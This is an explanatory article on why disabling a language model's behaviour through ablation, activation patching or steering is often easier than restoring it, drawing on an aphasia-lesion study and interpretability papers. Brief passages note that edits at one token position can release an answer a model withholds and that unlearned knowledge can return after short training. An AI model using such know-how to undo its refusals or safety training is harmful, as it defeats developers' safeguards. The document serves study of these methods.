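# Why breaking a neural network's behaviour is often easier than restoring it

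## What it means to break or repair a network's behaviour

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. After training, researchers can change the computations inside the network. When they do this to language models, the networks behind chatbots, they often find it easier to stop a behaviour than to restore one.

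*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 cases in which researchers disabled parts of a language model until its stories and recipes resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. In each case, they then removed a single pattern of internal activity linked to the disorder. This stopped the aphasia-like speech in 53 of the 54 cases but did not restore normal speech. The study's classifier, a separate program that sorts texts by type, labelled 52 of the 53 answers as machine garble. That label is somewhat harsh, since a cruder check for loops and non-words failed only 35 of them, but none of the 53 matched what the undamaged model had written.

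The removal ended the disorder but did not restore the speech, so whether it counts as a repair depends on which of those outcomes a person wanted. Distinguishing them requires some terms, starting with those for the network itself.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. A layer's output stays in the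 stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give the tokens so far, then copies a transformed piece of their vectors to the current position. Llama-2-7B-chat, a fairly small model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It contains neurons, units that each respond to some pattern in the vector and add something to the stream when active. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

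Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, give the arithmetic. Call the stream entering a layer *x*, the attention block *A* and the feed-forward block *F*. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream leaves the layer as

*x* + *A*(*x*) + *F*(*x* + *A*(*x*)).

Because the result is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution by deleting one term. But the input to *F* includes the output of *A*, so deleting a head also changes the input to everything downstream of it, and the effects may be complicated.

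Many methods assume that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the residual stream, and that the stream's component along that vector indicates how strongly the concept is present. Networks appear to fit in more of these directions than they have neurons by making them nearly perpendicular. As a result, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and silencing it to remove one can disrupt the others.

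### Where to intervene

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model processes. The network computes activations for a particular input and then discards them. Researchers can intervene in three places.

Researchers can change activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Activation patching copies activations saved from one run into another. Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations, or removes one. A common way to find a steering direction is to take the average activations on prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that bring out its opposite. The researcher then multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream. All of these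 changes are temporary, and the model returns to its original state once the researcher stops intervening.

They can also edit weights, and that change lasts. Zhang and Zhang's survey describes a typical method, which selects a small subset of the weights and searches for the change to them that best achieves a target, while a second term in the objective penalises changes to everything else the model does.

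Researchers can also fine-tune a network, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The researcher chooses the examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change and by how much. Fine-tuning and editing overlap in practice, since many edits also involve a little training.

### Break and repair

Breaking a network's behaviour means changing the network so that the behaviour stops or goes wrong. Repairing means changing the network so that a specified behaviour appears or returns. Both terms apply to a particular behaviour rather than the whole network, so a model with broken refusals may still write excellent French.

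Engineers who work on verified software define repair more strictly. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as modifying a trained network to satisfy a specification it would otherwise violate, with the secondary goal of keeping it good at its task. The specification pairs a set of inputs with the outputs allowed for them. A separate measure tracks how much the fix harms performance or changes the network, for instance the loss on the training task or the distance between the old and new weights. Experiments on language models often check whether the network meets the specification but test less strictly whether it still performs well. The garbled answers in the aphasia study show why both checks matter.

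The difficulty of repairing a failure also depends heavily on where the failure came from. An inflicted failure is one the experimenter caused, and repairing it can be as simple as putting a part back. In the aphasia study, for example, the researchers had the intact models, knew which heads they had switched off, and could compare any attempted repair with the original answer. A natural failure occurs without anyone damaging the model, so there is no intact state to copy, and repairing it means working out what the right internal state would have been. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) deals with natural failures in which a language model overlooks a clinical hazard.

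Some failures are borderline cases of broken behaviour. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studies models that fail when a problem's wording changes but its meaning does not. Nobody has altered the network, but a repair can still copy activations from a successful run on nearly the same question. The paper reports that this method, called activation patching, had a recovery rate of 71.7% for a Llama-3 model, 5.0% for a Mistral model and 0.0% for a Qwen model.

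### Four meanings of "easier"

The claim that breaking is easier than repairing can mean at least four things, and they come apart.

Breaking a behaviour can be easier in the sense that it requires changing fewer components. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss ruins a model. Setting three of Qwen2.5-72B's more than 1.1 billion neurons to zero reduced its score to zero on all seven benchmarks they tried and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.) Some models are less brittle; breaking Qwen2.5-32B took 45 neurons.

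In one result from the same study, breaking the model requires changing more neurons than undoing most of the damage. The critical set in Llama-3.2-1B has four neurons. Zeroing any three of them leaves perplexity below 25, against a normal 17.9, but zeroing all four raises it to about 1.6 million. Switching any one of the four back on in the ruined model therefore returns perplexity to near normal. However, this failure was inflicted deliberately, and the repairer knows exactly which neurons to switch on.

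"Easier" can also mean that the activations or weights move less. A change can be small by this measure even if it involves many components. For example, removing one direction after every layer affects the full depth of the network, but it removes only one dimension out of hundreds or thousands.

"Easier" can also mean needing less data or compute, such as fewer training examples, fewer steps or a shorter search. Switching off three neurons is a small change, but finding them among 1.1 billion also takes data and compute. Qin and colleagues needed little of either. They ranked the candidates using one 30-token passage and 100 noisy copies of it, then switched off the top-ranked neurons one by one until the model collapsed.

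Finally, breaking can be easier in the sense that it succeeds more often. *Interpretability without actionability* includes a control condition that pushes the model in a random direction and counts both corrections and new errors. Before the push, the model had missed 79 hazards and caught 65. At high strength, the random push corrected 3 of the 79 misses (about 4%) and spoiled 9 of the 65 correct detections (about 14%). Both rates involved the same components, size of push and amount of computation.

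### The labels depend on what one wants

Whether a change to a network counts as a break or a repair depends on what someone wants the network to do, not on anything inside it. Zhang and colleagues describe two experiments in which researchers silenced neurons by setting them to zero. In the first, they silenced the neurons that respond specifically to Chinese, and the model switched to English even where the prompt suggested otherwise. That is a break for a user who wanted Chinese. The second was a repair, because the models had been slipping into the wrong language, such as German during an English task, and silencing the interfering neurons restored the right one.

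In much of AI safety, stopping a harmful behaviour also counts as a repair, and researchers often do it by removal. In unlearning, for example, developers try to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model, so the deletion counts as a repair and the knowledge's return counts as a break.

"Breaking is easier than repairing" and "removing is easier than adding" amount to the same claim for a model that has lost its ability to tell a story, but they are opposites for unlearning. If deleted knowledge returns after a short bout of training, the unlearning was easy to break and the knowledge was easy to put back. Evidence for one claim can therefore be evidence against the other, so it helps to specify each time which behaviour somebody broke or repaired.

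### Three candidate explanations

Suppose that breaking really does come out easier across many experiments. There are three broad accounts of why.

The measurement account attributes the difference to how researchers score success. They usually count a behaviour as broken once it stops, which many outputs can satisfy, including garbled text, whereas a repair has to meet a specified target. Scoring can also make a repair look more successful than it is. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of this problem with a popular measure, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A corrupted model tends to favour the wrong answer strongly, so any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that answer's logit and raise the score, which looks like progress towards the right answer.

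The structural account attributes the difference to how networks compute. If a behaviour needs many parts working together, losing one can stop it, while restoring it requires all of them. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), changing activations at one token position was enough to release an answer that the model was withholding, but restoring a coherent refusal took changes across a wider stretch of the text. Structure can also favour repair. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compares cases where models recover from corrupted inputs without outside help with cases where they fail to recover. At full corruption strength, the network's response strayed about eight times further from a straight-line approximation in the failures than in the recoveries. On this account, the network's later computation undoes damage in some places, while in others small differences grow in ways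 that are hard to reverse.

The third account is that repair may face a real limit, at least with present tools. Researchers can find information in a model without being able to make the model act on it. In the clinical study, the models' activations distinguished hazards from non-hazards almost perfectly, more than 50 percentage points better than the models' answers did. Of the four correction methods tested, only one corrected more answers than it spoiled, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards.

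All three accounts could be partly true, but they make different predictions. If the gap between breaking and repairing comes from measurement, it should shrink once both are judged by the same test. If it comes from the network's structure, it should be wide for behaviours that need many parts at once, and narrow or reversed where one part can stand in for another. If it reflects a real limit, it should persist under better tests and show up most in natural failures, where there is nothing to copy. That limit would also constrain any safety method that relies on fixing a model after training.

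## Patching between two prompts: noising against denoising

Activation patching allows an unusually fair comparison between breaking and repairing a behaviour, because researchers cause the failure themselves and can use the same components for both. They run the model on two similar prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't. They then copy activations from the second run into the first to try to break the behaviour (noising), or from the first into the second to try to restore it (denoising).

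### One pair of prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the method with two landmarks. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". To find out which feed-forward blocks supply the city, a researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves every block's output. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one block's output with the saved version, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats the second run for each of the other blocks.

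The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both landmark prompts are English sentences that call for a place name, so patching between them changes only the landmark. Copying activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate where the model represents the language of the prompt. Ablation offers no such control, since setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries. But patching misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, however much the model depends on it.

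Suppose the behaviour being studied is answering "Rome". The Colosseum run is then the clean run and the Louvre run is the corrupted one. The procedure above is noising, because it copies corrupted activations into the clean run. If "Rome" disappears, the original activations were necessary. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, and if "Rome" appears, the copied activations were sufficient.

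If the researcher had cared about "Paris", the same patched run would have counted as denoising. So if a set of prompts includes every pair in both orders, and the score is the difference between the two answers' logits, noising and denoising must have the same average effect. They can differ consistently only if the corrupted prompt is of a different kind from the clean one, such as a string of random words. Heimersheim and Nanda say that sensitivity is typically high for noising and low for denoising, and that using prompts with only narrow differences brings the two closer, which they recommend.

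### AND gates and OR gates

Part of the gap comes from how components combine. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine three components, A, B and C, where C takes input from A and B, and only C affects the output. If C acts as an AND gate, it produces the behaviour only when A and B are both in their clean state, whereas if it acts as an OR gate, either one is enough.

| Patch | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
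| Noising A alone | breaks the behaviour | no effect |
| Denoising A alone | no effect | restores the behaviour |
| Noising C | breaks the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |
| Denoising C | restores the behaviour | restores the behaviour |

Noising finds all three components of an AND gate in one pass. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A leaves B corrupted. For an OR gate, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C, because corrupting A leaves B to do the work. (Heimersheim and Nanda's passage on the OR gate twice has "denoising" where the logic requires "noising". The table gives the corrected version.)

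An AND gate therefore has more places where a single patch breaks the behaviour than where a single patch repairs it. But a researcher who already knows about C needs only one patch to break or repair the behaviour.

Their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, also hypothetical, makes it clearer why C is special. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel", its initial vector, to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words.

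Noising finds four components the circuit needs: the two embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace", and restoring "Peace" leaves the neuron without "Nobel". Restoring the neuron works because its saved activation comes from a clean run and so already contains the result of all the earlier steps, even though those steps remain corrupted.

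Heimersheim and Nanda also consider patching individual connections between components. Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores "Prize". If the researcher instead corrupts every connection outside a chosen set, preserving "Prize" also requires keeping the connection from the head to the neuron clean. Repairing the behaviour therefore takes one fewer clean connection than preserving it. Both kinds of repair need a clean run to copy from, which isn't available for natural failures.

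Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share to the result. They argue that noising finds every connection into AND and ADDER gates, while denoising finds every one into OR and ADDER gates, so comparing the two lists sorts the connections by type. They sorted connections this way in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, then checked the sorting by removing connections. Removing one connection from an OR gate hardly changed the output, but removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. The OR gates almost always joined components that do the same job, and the AND gates tended to join components that do different jobs.

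If AND gates were much more common than OR gates, that alone would make networks easier to break than to repair one component at a time. Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether they are. One of their search methods found nearly equal numbers of AND and OR connections, but they had matched the noising and denoising lists to be about the same length. Two lists of equal length each contain the same number of entries that the other lacks, so the near-equal counts follow from the matching.

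### When contributions simply add

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ADDER gates contributed more to the output than AND or OR gates did. For components that simply add, whether breaking or repairing is easier is a matter of arithmetic. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works it out for an idealised network whose output is

*F*(*x*) = *F*₀(*x*) + Σ *α*ᵢ(*x*) *v*ᵢ.

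Here *x* is the input and *F*₀ is the part of the computation that no intervention changes. Each remaining term is a carrier, with a fixed direction *v*ᵢ and a number *α*ᵢ(*x*) for how active that direction is on *x*. A linear readout with a constant bias turns *F*(*x*) into a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. *β*ᵢ is the amount that one unit of carrier *i* adds to the score.

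Patching carrier *i* replaces its value in one run with its value from the other. This changes the score by *β*ᵢ times the carrier's contrast, which is the difference between the two values. Ablating the carrier sets its value to zero, which changes the score by −*β*ᵢ*α*ᵢ(*x*), an amount that depends only on the carrier's value in the run being ablated. Neither effect bounds the other. If a carrier has the value 3 on both inputs, patching it does nothing because it has no contrast, but ablating it removes three units. If a carrier is 0 on one input and 3 on the other, ablating it on the first input does nothing, but patching in its value from the second adds three units.

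This worked example is original to this reference, although its first half uses values from one of Khemais's proofs. Two carriers each have *β* = 1, with a value of +1 on the clean input and −0.5 on the corrupted one. Nothing else differs between the inputs. A positive score gives the right answer.

| State of the two carriers | Score with bias 0 | Score with bias −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | +2.0 | +0.8 |
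| One clean, one corrupted | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Both corrupted | −1.0 | −2.2 |

With bias 0, the clean run has a margin of 2 and the corrupted run a margin of −1. Denoising one carrier raises the corrupted run's margin to +0.5, which is enough to restore the right answer. Noising one carrier lowers the clean run's margin to the same +0.5, which is not enough to change the answer.

With bias −1.2, the clean run has a margin of 0.8 and the corrupted run has a margin of −2.2. Noising one carrier now takes the clean score to −0.7 and breaks the answer, while denoising one takes the corrupted score to −0.7 and fails to restore it. The carriers are the same and each patch still moves the score by 1.5 in either direction, so the change in bias alone has altered how far each run is from the point where the answer flips.

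In this model, breaking and repairing are equally strong, and the margins alone determine which one succeeds first. The same network behaves as an OR gate with bias 0 and as an AND gate with bias −1.2, so the type of gate can depend on where the threshold lies. The trade-off holds for any number *n* of equal carriers that together account for the whole difference between the runs. Unless a score lands exactly on zero, the number of patches needed to break the answer and the number needed to repair it add up to *n* + 1. For example, if breaking an answer takes two patches out of ten, repairing it takes nine.

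The example also shows why studies shouldn't compare a break by ablation with a repair by patching as if the two interventions were the same size. Ablating one carrier in the clean run lowers the score by 1.0, while noising it lowers the score by 1.5. In the corrupted run with bias 0, ablating one carrier raises the score from −1.0 to −0.5, which is too little to change the answer, although a single denoising patch is enough. Khemais uses this case to prove that every carrier can be sufficient under patching even when ablating any single one doesn't change the decision.

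### What nonlinearity adds

Real networks don't simply add, since a change to one component alters the input to those downstream. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the resulting gap between the two kinds of patch:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The noising effect is how much the score drops when a researcher corrupts one component and leaves the rest of the network clean. The denoising effect is how much the score rises when the researcher restores that component in an otherwise corrupted network. The interaction measures how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is zero when the effects of the component and the rest of the network add. Otherwise, its possible size grows with how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest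 of the network, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two.

The main test case is a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt names three different people instead of repeating one name. The score is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's logit.

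Head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name to the output. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the score by 2.575, while corrupting it in the clean run lowered the score by 0.294. By this measure, restoring the head had almost nine times the effect of corrupting it, and the interaction was −2.281. Other heads can partly compensate for losing a head like this one, which is a form of self-repair.

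Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone did almost nothing, because the heads that use its signal were still working on corrupted input. Corrupting one of them in the clean run did clear damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads, all nine were in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one was in the top 26 by denoising effect. The same circuit therefore has some parts that are easier to break and others that are easier to restore.

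How much the two rankings disagreed also depended on the prompts. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corruption only swapped the two names and 0.509 when it introduced three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the close agreement to the similarity of the prompts. The symmetry of the swaps probably contributes too, since reversing the order of a swap turns a break into a repair.

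They also tested 129 small transformers that a compiler had built directly from programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input tested, so noising and denoising gave the same result. Those networks keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Transformers can therefore lack the gap between noising and denoising, though trained language models seem to have it whenever the two prompts differ much.

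Khemais tested the additive model on small four-layer transformers trained to look up a value by its key. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the next token was the key itself or a fixed substitute that the network first had to translate back. In one network, patching the first layer's feed-forward block between the two formats changed the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that feed the same site left 57% of answers correct in the format tested. The component was thus usually sufficient under patching but necessary for fewer than half of the answers under ablation.

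The tests also produced a result that the additive model rules out. Removing one attention head made a network treat plain keys as substitutes on 93% of the test inputs chosen to reveal that error. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer as well almost entirely eliminated that error, but made the network treat substitutes as plain keys 97.7% of the time.

To find out when the additive model can be trusted, Khemais measured the interaction in five networks after removing various sets of components. In the first 14 cases, the additive model predicted the damaged network's answers well when the interaction was below a certain range and poorly when it was above, and no case fell within the range. Khemais then fixed this range and applied it to all 39 possible sets, 25 of them new. Nine cases broke the rule and seven fell within the range, so Khemais withdrew the claim of a threshold.

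The larger the interaction, the less often the additive model predicted the right answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In a separate network trained on a different lookup task, the correlation was −0.90 over 15 sets. The margin arithmetic is therefore a better guide where interactions are small, but nobody has found a cut-off for how small they must be.

### Patches that succeed by an unusual route

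A patch can also restore an answer without restoring the computation that normally produces it. The risk is greatest when researchers use training to find the single direction in a component's activations that changes the output most, then patch only that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units that outputs its input.

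For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so only the third contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on every normal input.

Suppose we patch a run on input 1 with activations from a run on input 5, copying only the component along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for input 5, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has its old value. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which is normally dormant but can affect the output.

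Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in a feed-forward block that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole block, which contains the direction, slightly increased that preference. For comparison, they trained a direction in the residual stream, at a point the information has to pass through. Its effect was 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference, and was still 127.5% after similar trimming.

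They found the same pattern with facts. Patching a trained direction could make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the entire block that contained the direction had almost no effect. They argue that this helps explain why some methods for editing facts work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider such pathways real features of distributed representations. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the trained direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components normally contribute to a behaviour, so three with an effect of that size would be enough to change the answer.

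Wu and colleagues' more technical objection is that the trimming test also rejects the genuine direction in the three-unit network, which lies along the third unit. Trimming removes the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, and patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens only if the trimmed direction keeps its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the objection. But the rescaled test doesn't detect the dormant pathway here, because trimming the mixed direction leaves the same remainder as trimming the genuine one. So the three-unit network helps explain the effect but can't show whether the test works.

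*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why trained patches end up on such routes. It proves that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole, to a first approximation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. In the three-unit network, patching from 1 to 5 along the mixed direction moves the output by +4. Patching along the perpendicular direction within the first two units moves the output by −4, and patching the third unit moves it by +4, which gives the correct total of +4.

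*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a related example in which two active parts of a layer always cancel and a patch changes only one of them, though it calls exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. The excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, however, were common. In one small model judging film reviews, a trained direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect the network itself produces instead of making the effect as large as possible.

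It is less clear how often ordinary models are vulnerable to this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so they would know when a patch had used one. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of trained patches' successes came mostly through the planted pathways, at least when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

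In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on such abnormal activity. The figure was about 30% in one test of subject-verb agreement in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from that search. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures may be undercounts.

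These routes can exaggerate the effect of a break as well as a repair. Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 patch, for example, was a break, since it pushed the model towards the wrong name. The routes matter more for repair, because a repair that works through a normally dormant pathway leaves the original fault in place, while someone who only wants to stop an answer may not care how it stopped. Patching the whole state at the same site is a simple check, because it involves no training and copies only what the network computed there. If a trained direction restores much more than the whole state does, the excess is not evidence that the direction has isolated the behaviour more cleanly.

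## Knocking out attention heads and trying to undo the damage

Most of the patching experiments concern a single word, such as "Rome" or "Mary", so breaking or repairing the behaviour means changing which of two tokens scores higher. The aphasia study compares breaking and repairing in storytelling, where a model can go wrong in many ways and only some of the texts it might write count as a normal telling.

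### Finding heads whose loss produces aphasia-like speech

People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop small words such as "the". People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little and substitute wrong words. To judge whether a damaged model resembled either group, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The training data also included 259 garbled model outputs, so that the classifier could tell aphasia from machine failure. It assigned new transcripts and outputs to the correct one of five classes 83.3% of the time, but recognised only 38% of the Wernicke transcripts.

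The researchers then used the classifier to search for heads to switch off. They first set the output of one head at a time to zero and ranked the heads by how strongly the resulting answer resembled the target type of aphasia. Next they switched off heads together, in that order, until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%. Finally they switched back on any heads they could while keeping the probability above 50%. The heads that stayed off made up a lesion, a set that produces the target speech when switched off together.

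The search covered 11 models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), for a total of 66 combinations. It succeeded in 54 and produced garbled text in the other 12. The lesions ranged from one head to 578. After losing 101 of its 1,600 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat began and ended its Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." It still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

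Causing a specific kind of damage can require a careful search, just as repair does. On the seven older models, which make up 42 of the combinations, the researchers also tried six methods that chose what to disable by comparison with patients' transcripts, without the classifier guiding the search. Each succeeded in 2 to 10 combinations, and one mostly produced garbled text. The classifier-guided search over heads succeeded in 38.

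The lesions also did damage beyond the story or recipe used to find them. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the median score fell from 8.5 to 4. But lesions for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced their target type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts.

### Six ways of undoing a lesion

The researchers counted a lesion as undone when the model's answer no longer resembled the target type of aphasia. A garbled answer can also meet this criterion, so the table below shows both how often each method undid the lesion and how often the result sounded normal.

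| Attempted repair | How often it undid the lesion | Share of those answers that sounded normal |
|---|---|---|
| Restore all the lesion's heads | 53 of 54 lesions | 55% |
| Restore one head | a median of 83% of a lesion's heads | 13% |
| Remove the lesion's own direction | 53 of 54 lesions | 0% |
| Remove a random direction | 50 or 51 of 54 lesions | 23% |
| Push against the lesion's own direction | 95% of pushes | 10% |
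| Push along a random direction | 91% of pushes | 6% |

For the first three methods, "normal" means the classifier labelled the answer as healthy speech. For the last three, the answer also had to pass the cruder check for loops and non-words. The 55% covers only lesions for which the classifier had accepted the original answer as normal.

Restoring heads meant copying in their saved outputs from the intact model while the damaged model processed the prompt. The heads stayed off while the damaged model generated its answer, because switching them on throughout would have recreated the original model. Restoring a single head usually ended the aphasia-like speech, but the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as garbled.

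The 15 short questions measure recovery better because fixed rules, not the classifier, score them. Restoring all the heads raised the median score from 4 to 8, close to the original 8.5. Restoring the single most helpful head raised it only to 5.5, although for large lesions the researchers tested only eight heads individually.

A lesion's own direction is computed in the usual way, as the difference between average activations on transcripts from the relevant patients and on transcripts from healthy speakers. The repair that left 52 of 53 answers garbled removed this direction after every layer. Random directions undid the lesions almost as often, which suggests that changes in almost any direction can easily disturb aphasia-like speech in these models. Removing a lesion's own direction also harmed undamaged models, whose answers then failed the check for loops and non-words in 20 of the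 54 cases. So part of the garbling probably comes from the attempted repair rather than the lesion.

A push adds a chosen amount of a direction after a single layer, so the researchers could match the sizes of different pushes. Pushing against the lesion's own direction restored fluent, normal-sounding speech almost twice as often as pushing in a random direction, so the lesion's direction carries some relevant information. Weak pushes worked best, and none of the strongest produced normal-sounding speech.

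### How much the experiment itself explains

Several features of the experiment weaken its evidence that language is simple to break and nearly impossible to repair.

The search prunes each lesion until leaving out any one of its remaining heads would bring the probability down to about 50% or below, so each lesion only just meets its target. The researchers found that leaving out a single head undid the lesion for 4,484 of 4,600 heads, and they attribute this largely to how they built the lesions. Pruning doesn't guarantee the same result when a head's clean output is restored only while the model reads the prompt. But a lesion that only just meets its target is still easy to undo, which probably contributes to the 83% figure.

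Pruning doesn't explain why most of the answers came out garbled. The classifier may have been slightly biased towards labelling answers as garbled, since 28 of its 259 garbled training examples came from restoring one component in a damaged model. It also labelled the intact model's answer as garbled for 13 of the 54 lesions, although all of those answers were fluent. But excluding these 13 lesions still leaves the share of garbled answers at 80%, and on the short questions, too, restoring one head recovered much less than restoring all of them.

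None of the 7,128 removals and pushes reproduced the intact model's answer word for word. This is a very strict standard, which a healthy person retelling Cinderella twice would also fail. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so one changed word early on could alter everything after it. In one case, damage had turned Llama-2-7B-chat's sandwich recipe into an emoji followed by "peanut Butt the jiggles and!" A weak push changed this to numbered instructions that began by spreading a layer of bread on the bottom of a pan. The new recipe differed from the original and wasn't very good, but it was recognisably an attempt at the task in ordinary English.

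The search for lesions was also much more extensive than the search for repairs. Ranking the heads alone took between 128 and 1,600 answers per model and task, and pruning could use up to 15,000 more. Repair by pushing against the lesion's own direction had 32 attempts per lesion, at eight layers and four strengths. At least one of these attempts produced fluent, normal-sounding speech in 38 of the 54 lesions (70%), while the search for lesions succeeded in 82% of its combinations. The gap is fairly small when each side is judged by its best attempt, even though repair had far fewer tries. "Normal-sounding" is a weaker goal than "correct", so this comparison probably makes repair look somewhat better than it was. Nobody has yet searched for repairs to these lesions as thoroughly as for the lesions themselves.

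Full restoration has the opposite problem, since it copies saved outputs from the intact model and so is no help with a natural failure.

### Why so much damage has so little effect

Networks can also withstand a lot of damage. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads could each be switched off alone without changing a word of the Cinderella story. Earlier studies cited in the aphasia paper removed most of a model's heads, or many whole attention layers, with little loss of performance. But Qin and colleagues ruined a model by silencing three neurons out of more than a billion.

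These results are compatible because components differ greatly in importance. A good search may find one that matters enormously, even though a component picked at random is unlikely to matter much. Models also differ in how well they resist damage. In Qwen3.5-2B, switching off heads one at a time changed the wording of the story for all but 1 of 336 heads. A small lesion can also have a narrow effect. Four of the 54 lesions consisted of one head, and those left the models' scores on exam questions practically unchanged.

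Another reason for this resistance, besides spare capacity, is self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for some of the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters completing 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was its direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer without passing through later layers. The second was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

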